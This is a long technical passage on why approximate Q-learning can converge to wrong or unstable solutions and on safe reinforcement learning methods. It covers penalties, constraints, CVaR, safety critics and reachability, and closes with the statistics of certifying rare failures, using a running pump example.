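The construction uses costs, which the learner minimises, and two features. The first feature is the true Q-function of the problem, so the weights (1, 0) are exactly right. The second is the true Q-function of a problem with the same transitions but different costs. Under certain conditions, weights near (0, 1) are also a solution, and learning that starts near either solution moves towards it.

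In their numerical example, with two states, two actions and γ = 0.75, the optimal policy always takes the second action. The wrong solution differs only in the first state, where it takes the first action. Calculated from the example's transition probabilities and costs, the discounted cost starting from the first state is 6.56 for the wrong policy and 2.92 for the optimal one.

The wrong solution survives because its own policy produces data that fit it. The wrong Q-function gives the correct costs for the actions that policy takes and is badly wrong only about the alternatives. It estimates the cost of taking the second action in the first state as 8.57, when the true cost is 2.92, so the learner almost never takes that action. The pump learner that never tried the fast speed was stuck in a similar way, but any amount of continued exploration would have corrected its table. Here the learner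 does explore, with probability 0.001 at each step, but the exploratory data count for too little in the fit to move the shared weights far.

Mehta and Meyn ran Q-learning ten times from one starting point. Nine runs converged to the right solution and one approached the wrong one. In a larger experiment, they started 500 runs from a point between the two solutions, and the runs split about evenly. The runs differed only in the random choices made during learning.

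Choosing every action at random removes the wrong solution in this example, and learning then reaches the right weights from any starting weights. But random choice also makes the one-weight example fail, and on the pump an even mixture of speeds makes the weight diverge. Mehta and Meyn note that no available theory explains why purely random training succeeds in their example.

### Three runs from one starting point

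*Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration* (Gopalan and Thoppe, 2022) shows a wider range of outcomes on an equally small problem. The problem has two states, two actions, γ = 0.9 and an exploration rate of 0.05. The learner is a variant of DQN with a replay store and a target network, but it uses two features in place of a neural network. One feature is Q* itself, so the weights (1, 0) reproduce Q* exactly. All runs start from the same weights, chosen so that the initial greedy policy is already optimal.

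One of three runs converges to the optimal policy. Another settles on a worse policy, and the third ends up switching between two policies that are both worse than the one it started with.

The rewards and transition probabilities they give make it possible to work out how much worse. The problem has only four deterministic policies. Starting from the first state, their discounted rewards are:

| Action in first state | Action in second state | Discounted reward | Outcome of learning |
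|---|---|---|---|
| second | first | 2.58 | one run converges here |
| second | second | 0.39 | one run converges here |
| first | first | −1.34 | one run alternates between this policy |
| first | second | −2.38 | and this one |

The run that oscillates thus alternates between the two worst policies available.

To explain this, Gopalan and Thoppe divide the plane of possible weights into four regions, one for each greedy policy. Within a region, the policy and therefore the data distribution are fixed, so the average update pulls the weights towards a single point, which they call a landmark. When the weights cross into another region, the policy and data distribution change, and the average update suddenly pulls the weights towards a different landmark.

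If a region contains its own landmark, the weights can settle there, whether the policy is good or bad. Two of the four regions do, which explains the two runs that converge. For the other two policies, each landmark lies in the other policy's region. Data from either policy make the other one look better, so the weights move to the boundary between the regions and then along it to a point where the pulls toward the two landmarks cancel. The weights converge to that point, but the greedy policy keeps switching because tiny movements carry them across the boundary.

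In another of their problems, with γ = 0.75, the weights converge to the same point from every start, but the greedy policy there is the worst of the four. It is worth −4.36 from the first state, while the best policy is worth −0.34. The features cannot represent Q* exactly, but some weights do make the best policy greedy, and learning moves away from them. More data or repeated runs would lead to the same policy.

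Gopalan and Thoppe also apply their analysis to tables. The average update still changes abruptly when the greedy policy changes, because that policy determines the data. But whichever policy is greedy, the average update reduces the largest error in the table, so learning cannot settle on wrong values. With shared weights, there is in general no quantity that always decreases in this way.

### Exploration that keeps the weights bounded

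For years, researchers widely believed that linear Q-learning could diverge however the learner explored. Sean Meyn proved in 2024 that under one family of exploration rules the weights stay bounded. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2*, then established how fast they reach the bounded region. The version of the rule in their analysis chooses action a in state s with probability

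$$\mu_w(a \mid s) = \frac{\epsilon}{|A|} + (1-\epsilon)\,\frac{e^{\kappa_w Q_w(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\kappa_w Q_w(s,b)}}$$

The first term is ordinary random exploration. The second favours actions with high estimates, more strongly when κ_w is larger. When the weight vector is longer than 1, κ_w equals a constant κ₀ divided by that vector's length, so doubling all the weights does not change the policy. The result requires ε to be small enough and κ₀ large enough, which keeps the learner close to greedy.

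The pump with one weight shows why this helps. A learner that mostly follows its own estimates runs the pump fast, and the data from fast steps keep the weight low. Suppose it uses ε-greedy exploration with ε = 0.1, and a new pump replaces each broken one. About 95% of the steps are then fast, and the weight settles at 10.29. The policy is correct, but the 5% of slow steps are enough to raise the estimate for fast to 20.6, which is more than even an unbreakable pump could earn.

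Liu and colleagues prove a bound on the average squared length of the weights after t steps. The bound has one part that depends on the starting weights and shrinks toward zero as t grows, and another that stays constant. For a table under a similar exploration rule, they prove that the average squared distance from Q* falls to zero.

Weights that stay bounded need not converge. Mehta and Meyn prove convergence under this kind of exploration only for learners with a single weight, and even then the limit may differ between runs. With two weights, the general theory does not rule out the weights circling forever, and with more weights the behaviour could be more complicated. Mehta and Meyn's example with two solutions satisfies the conditions of the boundedness theorem.

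### What a target network can and cannot stabilise

In the two-state example with data from the first state only, DQN's frozen target network slows the divergence without stopping it. While the copy is frozen at w, the current weight approaches 1.98w, and the next copy raises the target. If the weight is copied every 100 updates, it passes 10,000 after about 1,300 updates, compared with 99 without the frozen copy.

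Lee (2026) derives the exact effect of the copying period in *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning*. With a period of one update, the method is ordinary Q-learning. As the period grows, the updates between copies come closer to a complete refit, and the method approaches projected value iteration, which alternates between an exact backup and a least-squares fit. A long period therefore gives convergence if projected value iteration is stable and the step size is not too large.

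Two examples from Lee and Lim show that either outcome is possible. Both have zero rewards, one action per state and γ = 0.9, and both use average updates, so there is no noise.

In one example, a single state has the feature 10 and the step size is 0.5. Each Q-learning update multiplies the weight by −4, while projected value iteration multiplies it by 0.9. The step size is too large for the feature and too large for Lee's theorem to apply. With a step size of 0.01, the weight no longer diverges, with or without a target network.

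In the other example, adding a target network can make Q-learning diverge, and the step size is not the cause. The two states have features 1 and −10, the first state supplies 99% of the data, and the step size is 0.1. Ordinary Q-learning reaches the correct weight of 0 in a single update, while projected value iteration multiplies the weight by about −4 at each iteration. Lee's formula gives the behaviour for every copying period between these two extremes. Copying every two updates multiplies the weight by −0.80 per period, so learning converges, but copying every three multiplies it by −1.44, so learning diverges.

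With several actions, the greedy policy can change between copies, so Lee considers one matrix of error multipliers for each deterministic policy. The method converges if no sequence of these matrices can make errors grow in the long run. Because this test covers the worst case, a system that fails it may still converge. A table always passes for step sizes up to 1, and longer periods between copies reduce the error more per copy.

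The matrices contain the transition probabilities, which a model-free learner does not have, so it cannot check the condition directly. A project would have to estimate a model to know whether its model-free method is safe from divergence.

### Changing the equation instead

A penalty on large weights can force convergence. Yang, Lim and Lee (2026), in *Periodic Regularized Q-Learning*, combine periodic target copies with a penalty of η/2 times the squared length of the weights. For suitably scaled features, any η above 2 makes the combined backup and fit a contraction. They prove bounds on the error remaining after a given number of updates when learning from sampled data, including data from a single trajectory. They also give examples in which learning fails without the penalty or without the periodic copies.

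The method converges to the solution of an equation that includes the penalty. On the pump log with only slow steps, a penalty of η = 1 gives w = 5, so the estimates are 5 for slow and 10 for fast. With η = 2.8, they are 0.5 and 1. Both results are stable, but they depend far more on the choice of η than on the pump. The preference for fast comes entirely from the feature, since the log contains no fast steps.

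Another approach, which goes back to Baird, minimises the squared difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation. Q-learning adjusts the estimate without accounting for the resulting change in the target. Minimising the squared difference accounts for both changes, and in the two-state example it brings w to 0. Lee and Yang (2026), in *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control*, prove for linear approximation that a suitable descent method always has limit points and that each is stationary, meaning no small change of the weights gives a first-order improvement.

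This approach has two drawbacks. First, the maximum makes the error surface uneven, so it can have several stationary points. In Mehta and Meyn's example, the squared mismatch has two local minima, and runs end at either one. Second, the approach is hard to use without a model. It needs the square of an average over next states, and squaring the result of a single observed step adds that step's randomness to the error. The standard correction draws two independent next states from the same state and action. A simulator can do this easily, but a real pump that has just broken cannot repeat the step.

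### Convergence results for DQN itself

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence and Sample Complexity Analysis of Deep Q-Networks*, prove convergence for DQN with a genuine multi-layer network, a target network, a replay store and ε-greedy exploration. Their main assumptions are:

1. Some setting of the network's weights satisfies the Bellman equation with zero error.
2. The transitions in each training batch are independent samples from the long-run distribution of the current exploration policy.
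3. The initial weights are close enough to the ideal ones.

Under these conditions, the distance to the ideal weights shrinks by a constant factor with each refresh of the target network, until only a sampling error remains. The factor is at best γ, so with γ = 0.99 it takes about 69 refreshes to halve the distance. The remaining error is proportional to

$$\frac{C}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt{N}}$$

where N is the number of samples and C measures how often the learned policy and the optimal one choose different actions. More exploration enlarges the region from which learning succeeds, but slows convergence. This supports the usual practice of exploring a lot at first and less later.

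A very large network makes the first assumption more plausible. The second is a fair approximation when the store holds a million transitions and the policy changes slowly. The third is the hardest to justify because nobody knows the ideal weights or can measure the distance to them. A good starting policy is not enough. Gopalan and Thoppe's three runs all began with the optimal greedy policy and features that could represent Q* exactly, but two still ended badly because their starting weights were too far from (1, 0).

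Other analyses of Q-learning with neural networks replace the third assumption with others. Gopalan and Thoppe note that several assume a fixed behaviour policy that is close to optimal or meets similar conditions. An operator who already had a nearly optimal policy would need the method less.

### How often DQN diverged in practice

DQN learned to play dozens of Atari games, so the deadly triad evidently does not always cause divergence. In 2018 Hado van Hasselt and colleagues investigated this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* by training many variants of DQN on Atari games. They clipped rewards to between −1 and 1 and set γ = 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. When a run's estimates exceeded that limit, they called it "soft divergence".

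Estimates rarely grew without limit. Soft divergence was common, especially in variants that computed their targets with the current network instead of a separate copy. Estimates often rose to impossible levels and later came back down. Some of this rise comes from taking the maximum, which causes overestimation even in a table. Double DQN reduces this overestimation.

These measurements are old, and they come from games in which the learner constantly collects new data with its own policy. This keeps the data close to what the learned policy would produce, which tends to keep the weights from diverging, as in the pump example. A fixed log from cautious operators lacks this protection, which is another reason that estimates learned from it can be badly wrong for actions missing from the data.

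The test for soft divergence takes little computation and would catch the pump estimates of 5,500 and 20.6, but it would miss the estimates of 5 and 10 under the penalty, or a learner that has settled on a bad policy with plausible values. Gopalan and Thoppe cite experiments from 2020 and 2022 in which methods of this family oscillated between policies, had several resting points, or consistently reached the worst policy, and the estimates can look normal in such cases.

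### Bounded, convergent and good

"The algorithm is stable" can mean that the weights stay bounded, that they converge, or that they converge to a good policy. None of these claims implies the next. In Gopalan and Thoppe's oscillating run, the weights converge but the policy does not settle. A policy can also be good when its value estimates are inaccurate, as with the pump learner that runs fast with an estimate of 20.6. The results above differ in which of these claims they address.

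| Method and conditions | Weights stay bounded | Weights converge | Limit is a good policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table, under the standard conditions | Yes | Yes, to Q* | Yes, optimal |
| Linear, nearly greedy exploration (Liu and colleagues) | Yes | Proved only for a single weight | No guarantee |
| Linear, target network that passes the worst-case test (Lee) | Yes | Yes, to the projected solution | No guarantee |
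| Linear, target copies and a penalty (Yang and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, to the penalised solution | No guarantee |
| Linear, minimising the squared mismatch (Lee and Yang) | Yes | Every limit point is stationary | No guarantee |
| Neural network, ideal weights exist and the start is close (Zhang and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, up to sampling error | Yes, if the remaining error is small enough |

An engineer can check the first claim by plotting the weights during training, and the same plot gives some evidence for the second. Checking the third requires measuring how the policy performs. Since convergence is uncertain, Mehta and Meyn recommend training several times, estimating the cost of each resulting policy, and keeping the best. They estimated the cost of each policy from their 500 runs by simulating it. Without a simulator, an operator would have to try every policy, including the bad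 ones, on the real plant.

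## Why the policy with the highest expected reward can be unsafe

A Q-learner that has found Q* exactly still runs the pump fast at every step, and the chance that this breaks the pump within 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.99^1000, or more than 99.99%. Each fast step gives 1 more reward than a slow one, but has a 1% chance of breaking the pump and losing its future reward, which has a discounted value of 16.51. This risk lowers the expected return by 0.165, so the net expected gain from running fast is 0.835.

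This decision is right if pumps are cheap and the rewards include everything the operator cares about, but not if the pump must never break, because in the expected reward, enough production can offset the loss from a failure.

### How large a penalty has to be

Let C be the penalty for breaking the pump and p the probability that a fast step breaks it. Always running fast is then worth (2 − pC)/(1 − γ(1 − p)), and always running slow is still worth 1/(1 − γ). Slow is better when

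$$C > \frac{1}{p} - \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.9 the last term is 9, so C has to exceed 91 if p = 0.01 and 991 if p = 0.001. An engineer who believes p is 0.01 might set C to 500 to be safe. If p is really 0.001, the optimal policy still runs fast at every step, and every pump eventually breaks. Choosing a large enough penalty therefore requires knowing the transition function, which the learner was supposed to do without, and estimating such a small probability takes a great many trials.

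Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, prove a general result for deterministic systems. They call a state viable if some policy can avoid failure from it forever. A car ten metres from a wall may not have crashed yet, but at high speed it is no longer viable. They assume that once failure has become unavoidable, it arrives within T_f steps. A finite penalty C* then exists such that, for every larger penalty, the optimal policy never fails from a viable state and earns as much as any safe policy can. In discrete time, a sufficient value is

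$$C^* = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T_f}}\left[R_U\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T_f+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{R_{\text{out}}-R_{\text{in}}}{\gamma} - V_{\min}\right]$$

R_U is the largest reward available in a state that is no longer viable. R_out is the largest reward for an action that does not lead to a viable state, and R_in is the smallest reward for an action that does. V_min is the lowest value of any viable state under the best safe policy. T_f and the set of viable states both depend on the transition function, so the formula shows which quantities determine the penalty but can rarely be used to calculate it in practice.

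In one example, a simplified satellite fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range, and the discount factor γ is 0.6. If the satellite is rewarded only for resting exactly at the target point, any penalty for failure above zero is enough to make the policy with the highest expected reward safe. If it also earns a reward of 1 for being near the target at any speed, it can collect rewards on its way to a crash, and the penalty has to be 111.

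The theorem does not cover random transitions, but Massiani and colleagues expect it to extend to systems that some policy can keep safe with certainty. The pump is such a system, and its threshold grows without limit as p approaches 0.

### Why not simply make the penalty enormous

In theory, a larger penalty does no harm as long as some policy is perfectly safe. But suppose that a slow step also breaks the pump, with probability 0.001, and that the operator can switch the pump off for a reward of 0. With γ = 0.9 and p = 0.01, fast is optimal for penalties below about 103, slow between 103 and 1,000, and off above 1,000, so a penalty set very high as a precaution would shut the plant down.

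Large penalties also make learning noisier. In the original pump problem with C = 1,000, a fast step that the pump survives gives a target of 11 and one that breaks it gives −998, assuming the table has the correct value of 10 for slow. The standard deviation of the target is about 100, compared with 1.6 without a penalty. The difference in value between the two speeds also grows, from 0.835 to 9.09, but ranking them with the same reliability still takes about 30 times as many samples. Massiani and colleagues warn that very large penalties can lead to poor exploration and numerical trouble, and advise using the smallest one that suffices. With a neural network, the values of viable and doomed states share weights, and it is not known whether any finite penalty then guarantees safety.

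### How discounting shrinks distant failures

The threshold also depends on γ. With p = 0.01, it is 99 at γ = 0.5, 91 at γ = 0.9 and 1 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.999, slow is optimal without any penalty because the learner gives enough weight to the years of production that a failure would end.

The effect is stronger when the damage takes time to show. If a fast step cracks the casing and the pump breaks 50 steps later, a penalty of 91 counts for only 0.47 when the agent decides, with γ = 0.9. To offset this discounting, the penalty would have to be 194 times as large. This is the factor 1/γ^(T_f) in Massiani and colleagues' formula, and it rises to about 38,000 for a delay of 100 steps. They recommend penalising the earliest doomed state the system can recognise, here the crack rather than the breakdown.

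A larger discount factor γ is not always safer. If safe operation earns negative rewards, for instance because energy costs money, a larger γ gives more weight to future negative rewards. An early failure that ends the episode can then have a higher expected return than continued safe operation.

### A limit on expected cost

A constrained Markov decision process separates safety from reward. Each step has a reward r and a cost c, and the task is to find the policy that solves

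$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

The designer no longer has to express a failure in units of reward, but has to choose the limit d. An exact solution guarantees only that the average cost per run is within that limit. If d is 25, a policy with a cost of 0 in nine runs out of ten and 250 in the tenth meets the limit.

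Suppose each pump breakage has a cost of 1 and the limit d is 0.05. The best policy within this limit runs the pump fast on a random 52% of steps and earns 14.55. Each pump still breaks eventually with probability 1, but the discounted cost stays low because most breakages happen far in the future.

*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) argues that a positive limit makes sense for wear or energy use, but not where any violation is a catastrophe. With a limit of d = 0, the guarantee holds for every run, because non-negative costs can average zero only if they are almost surely always zero. For the pump, the exact solution is then always to choose slow, whatever the value of p.

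The usual way to learn a solution is to subtract λ times the cost from the reward and adjust λ, the Lagrange multiplier, during training, raising it when the measured cost exceeds the limit and lowering it otherwise. In the pump example, the optimal policy always chooses fast when λ is below 91 and always chooses slow when λ is above 91. At exactly 91, every mixture of the two is equally good, so even the correct multiplier does not single out the 52% policy. Massiani and colleagues show the same thing with a two-action example and conclude that penalties alone are poorly suited to problems that allow a non-zero risk. In experiments with several constrained methods, *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that most struggled to find a consistently safe policy because training oscillated near the limit.

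With d = 0 the oscillation disappears, but as Wagner and colleagues point out, the multiplier can then only go up. A low starting value can permit unsafe behaviour, and a high one can leave the system permanently overcautious. The learner can also only estimate the expected cost, and its estimate is zero for any action that has not failed yet.

### Scoring a policy by its worst runs

Another approach changes the quantity to maximise. Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, is the average result over the worst share β of runs. For the discounted reward G of a run,

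$$\text{CVaR}_\beta(G) = \max_c \Big\{\, c - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(c - G,\, 0)\big] \Big\}$$

If the CVaR is exact, it guarantees that at most a fraction β of runs do worse than it. With β = 0.05 and p = 0.01, always running fast has a CVaR of 5.31, because in its worst 5% of runs the pump breaks within about five steps. Always running slow has a CVaR of 10, so it is better by this measure.

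If p is 0.001, the ranking reverses. In the worst 5% of runs, the pump now lasts up to 51 steps. Most of the discounted reward has come in by then, and the CVaR of always fast is 16.45. CVaR protects against low returns, which doesn't necessarily protect against failures.

The worst 5% of outcomes are even harder to account for when the policy must be learned, because only about one run in twenty provides data on them. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) note in *Learning to be Safe* that conditional value at risk (CVaR) methods also give no guarantee about the policies the learner tries during training.

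### A separate critic for the failure probability

Srinivasan and colleagues train a second network, a safety critic, whose only job is to estimate the probability of a future failure. Let I(s) be 1 in a failure state and 0 elsewhere. The critic learns from the equation

$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = I(s) + \big(1 - I(s)\big)\,\gamma_{\text{safe}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\big]$$

where a' is the action that the policy takes in the next state. The system then rejects any action whose estimate exceeds a threshold ε and chooses among the rest. Training starts in a setting where failures are tolerable, and the critic then restricts the policy while it learns a harder task.

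They prove that every policy tried during this second phase keeps its discounted failure probability within ε, under four assumptions:

1. The critic's estimate is exactly right for every state and action it has met.
2. Every action leads into a given failure state either with probability 0 or with probability above ε.
3. The training data for the critic cover the states and actions that come up later.
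4. Every safe state has an action that can lead to another safe state.

The first assumes away the main difficulty of learning a critic. The second rules out rare failures, so it excludes the pump whenever ε is 0.01 or more.

A policy that is certain to fail can pass the safety threshold even when the critic is exact. On the pump with γ_safe = 0.9, the exact critic value for always running fast is 0.009/0.109 = 0.083, so a threshold of 0.1 allows it at every step. The value rises to 0.50 with γ_safe = 0.99 and to 0.91 with γ_safe = 0.999. Removing the discount gives the correct failure probability of 1, but it leaves the value for always running slow undetermined. The equation for that policy reduces to Q_safe = Q_safe, which any number satisfies, so the critic would keep its initial value.

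Wang, Jing and colleagues (2024), in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning*, describe the same accumulation of risk in control systems that limit it only over the next moment. To prevent this, they place conditions on the long-term failure probability, which they compute offline for a system described by a stochastic differential equation.

The learned critic reduced failures in experiments. A simulated four-legged robot first learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second and then had to reach 0.4. During this second phase it fell in about 5% of cases with the critic, and about three times as often without it. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between lava pits, the failure rate was about 1%. The method also had fewer failures than an alternative that learns a distribution of returns and optimises its predicted worst cases. Still, a 5% failure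 rate is far from what the theorem guarantees.

### Safety as a minimum over time

Reachability analysis, a branch of control theory, avoids adding up costs. It uses a safety margin g(s), such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is negative in failure states. The value of a state is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the system does its best to keep clear. *CrossSafe* (2026) gives the corresponding equation for a deterministic system with next state s':

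$$V(s) = \min\big\{\, g(s),\; \max_a V(s') \,\big\}$$

If V(s) is positive, some policy keeps the system out of failure forever. Reward does not appear in the equation for V, so no amount of reward can offset a collision. But the equation, like the one for the undiscounted critic, can have more than one solution. For a parked car with a margin of 5, the equation becomes V = min{5, V}, which is true for any V up to 5.

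In 2019 Jaime Fisac and colleagues made the equation usable for Q-learning by adding a discount:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,g(s) + \gamma \min\big\{\, g(s),\; \max_a V(s') \,\big\}$$

The discounted version is a contraction, so it has exactly one solution. *λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets the discount γ as the probability that the episode continues, and notes that the discounted value approaches the original value only as γ approaches 1.

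For smaller γ, the solution can classify an unsafe state as safe. Suppose a cart is rolling towards an edge at one metre per step and nothing can stop it. Let the margin be its distance from the edge, or −1 after it falls. The true value is −1 everywhere because the cart always falls. With γ = 0.9, however, the discounted value is positive when the cart is 4 metres or more from the edge, so the cart is classified as safe. With γ = 0.99, this happens from 13 metres.

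Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, removed this error for tasks in which the system has to reach a target as well as avoid failure. They add a function l(s) that is positive inside the target and negative outside it. With signs chosen so that positive is good, their equation is

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\min\{l(s),\, g(s)\} + \gamma \min\Big\{ g(s),\; \max\big\{ l(s),\; \max_a V(s') \big\} \Big\}$$

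Away from the target, l(s) is negative, so discounting pulls the value down instead of up. Hsu and colleagues prove that for any γ below 1, every state with a positive value can reach the target safely, and that the set of these states approaches the set of all states that can do so as γ approaches 1. Tabular Q-learning converges to this discounted value function under the usual conditions. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes another discounted equation that is meant to keep the original meaning of reachability.

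They also compared this objective with ordinary discounted costs in a task where a point moves past obstacles. Discounted costs worked well with a collision penalty of 1 but much less well with 0.1. With two thin obstacles in the way, the discounted version failed to steer around them from the central region, even when training episodes ended at each collision.

The guarantee no longer held with a neural network. Hsu and colleagues trained double deep Q-networks and measured the false-success rate, or how often the network predicts success from a state where its own policy then fails. The rate was 6.6% and 7.9% for two versions of a simple car, 20% for a lunar lander and 23.3% for a pursuit game between two cars. Simulating the policy before trusting the prediction reduced the rate for the cars to zero, but this requires an accurate simulator.

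These equations assume that each action has a single outcome. For systems with disturbances, *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a robust version in which the disturbance is an opponent that always picks the worst possible outcome. In the pump example, this makes the fast action unsafe for any p above zero, so the designer only needs to know that a breakage can happen, not how likely it is. A learner still has to discover that a breakage is possible. According to the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), methods that handle disturbances have to learn an additional model or a policy for the opponent.

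The table shows the choice under each criterion for the original pump when the problem is solved exactly with γ = 0.9. The CVaR row compares only the always-fast and always-slow policies.

| Criterion | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | Fast | Fast |
| Expected reward with a penalty of 500 | Slow | Fast |
| Expected discounted failures at most 0.05 | Fast on 52% of steps | Fast |
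| Expected discounted failures exactly 0 | Slow | Slow |
| CVaR over the worst 5% of runs | Slow | Fast |
| Safety critic with a threshold of 0.1 | Fast | Fast |
| Worst case over possible outcomes | Slow | Slow |

The two criteria that select slow in both columns rule out any action that carries risk. They therefore give no guidance when every available action carries some risk, as is normal in medicine and on the road.

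### Catastrophes that a network forgets

A deep Q-network can also return to catastrophes even when its objective favors avoiding them. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) demonstrates this with a game called Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1, moves left or right by 0.01 per step with random noise of about the same size, and earns a reward equal to the position. Going past either end causes a fall and ends the episode. The best policy is simply to climb near the top and turn back before the edge.

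DQN, with one hidden layer of 128 units, quickly learned a good policy. As training continued, it collapsed into always moving right, and the player fell again. On Cart-Pole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, it settled into a constant failure rate.

Lipton and colleagues attribute this to forgetting. A policy that avoids the edge produces no new data about it, and old falls drop out of the replay buffer. If the buffer holds a million transitions, it contains no falls after a million steps without one. The reward for climbing then raises the value estimates near the edge, since no stored falls keep them low. A large penalty does not help once the transitions that contain it are gone. A Q-table avoids this kind of forgetting because updating one entry leaves the others unchanged.

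One remedy is to train a second network to estimate the probability of a catastrophe within a set number of steps. It trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states, stored separately so that the dangerous ones are never lost. Q-learning then subtracts the network's estimate, multiplied by a constant, from its target. On Adventure Seeker, every learner with this "intrinsic fear" stopped falling within 14 runs. Replaying catastrophes more often did not improve on DQN. On the Atari game Seaquest, the fear model raised the score but left the rate of lost lives about the same.

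The experiments are a decade old and used small networks, so their failure rates can't be assumed to hold for current systems. But forgetting remains a problem. The 2024 survey of reachability methods lists it among the obstacles to safety guarantees, and *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) continues the work on learned fear signals.

### What current safe-learning methods achieve

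*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) tested seven safe-learning methods on eight simulated robot tasks at three levels of difficulty. Most of the methods build on PPO, which adjusts the policy directly instead of deriving it from action values. Each setting had ten runs of 500 million steps, and a policy counted as safe if its average cost per episode was below 25. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which some of the methods met this limit, and how often each earned the highest reward among the safe ones.

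| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Best safe reward, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ignoring costs | 25 | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| PPO with costs subtracted from the reward | 88 | 38 | 25 | 1 |
| PPO with an adjusted multiplier | 88 | 100 | 100 | 2 |
| P3O, with a rising penalty | 62 | 75 | 75 | 8 |
| PPO-Sauté, with a safety budget in the state | 38 | 25 | 12 | 1 |

The plain penalty worked on most of the easy tasks and failed on most of the hard ones. Adjusting the multiplier gave the best safety record, 96% of tasks overall, but rarely a high reward. *CAPSULE* (2026) reports the opposite result for another multiplier method on a simulated hopping robot. That method collected more reward than the others because it broke the constraints. When Tomilin and colleagues replaced the sensor readings with camera images, the cost limit became harder to meet, and no method learned anything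 useful on five of the eight tasks.

An average cost below 25 still allows many violations. Wagner and colleagues applied a stricter test, a cost limit of zero, to their own method and ten others on the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, and measured the share of episodes without a violation. On a task where a simulated car has to reach goals among hazards, that share ranged from 15% to 89%. The two safest methods had negative average rewards, so they avoided violations largely by not doing the task. Wagner and colleagues' method completed 66% of episodes without a violation and earned a positive reward. On easier tasks, such as keeping a hopping robot below a speed limit, several methods had essentially no violations.

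None of these figures comes from a deep Q-network, but Tomilin and colleagues found that methods that learn from stored transitions, as DQN does, performed about as well as the others. Wagner and colleagues suspect that part of the remaining gap comes from rare cost signals and noisy estimates from limited data, which affect every method. They recommend adding safeguards during deployment, such as a shield that replaces unsafe actions. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports no violations with such a shield on the same benchmark.

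## What trial runs can and cannot establish about rare failures

A run of trials without a failure is evidence that failures are rare, but the number of trials limits how rare we can conclude they are. If a fast step breaks the pump with probability 0.01, then 100 fast steps pass without a breakage 36.6% of the time. It takes 299 fast steps to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one breakage.

### Counting failure-free trials

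The same arithmetic gives an upper limit on an unknown failure probability p. The chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1−p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is 2.996. If p were larger, a clean record would be less than 5% likely. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths. After 100 operations without a death, the true risk could still be as high as 3%.

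| Claim | Failure-free trials for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| A fast step breaks the pump less than one time in nine | 26 steps |
| It does so less than one time in 100 | 299 steps |
| It does so less than one time in 1,000 | 2,995 steps |
| The pump breaks in less than 1% of runs of 1,000 steps | 299 runs, or 299,000 steps |

Only the first row matters for reward, because slow is the better speed only if fast breaks the pump more than one time in nine. A learner can therefore have good evidence for the best policy long before anyone knows whether that policy breaks a pump every hundred steps or every ten thousand.

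The rule applies only if the trials are independent, they resemble real operation, and the policy stays the same throughout. A thousand test drives on dry roads, for example, give no upper limit on the failure rate on ice. If the learner updates its policy after the trials, the count of trials starts again from zero, because the earlier trials tested a different policy.

Aviation has much stricter targets, commonly 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for a failure that could destroy an aircraft. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains this figure as an overall target of one accident in ten million hours, divided among about 100 failure conditions that could each be fatal. By the rule of three, showing a rate of 10⁻⁹ with 95% confidence takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years for one aircraft. A system that only just meets the target would have a 5% chance of passing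 this test. For a 90% chance, its failure rate would have to be about 28 times lower than the target.

In the early 1990s, Butler and Finelli of NASA did a similar calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* for a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission. The first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear with one copy of the system on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

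Butler and Finelli also considered whether developers could repair the software after each failure and extrapolate the improvement. This resembles retraining a controller after every accident. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six stages of repair. They fitted a trend to each of six such programs and assumed it would continue. Even so, finding the last bug that had to be fixed to reach the target failure rate would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing, depending on the program.

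### Where simulation helps

A simulator that runs a thousand times faster than real time, on a thousand machines, can supply the three billion hours in 125 days. But the result only limits the failure rate of the simulated system, which may differ from that of the real one. In the earlier pump example, the simulator's failure probability is 0.001, while the true value is 0.01. Three million simulated steps would estimate the 0.001 to within about 2%, and running more would make that estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 0.01.

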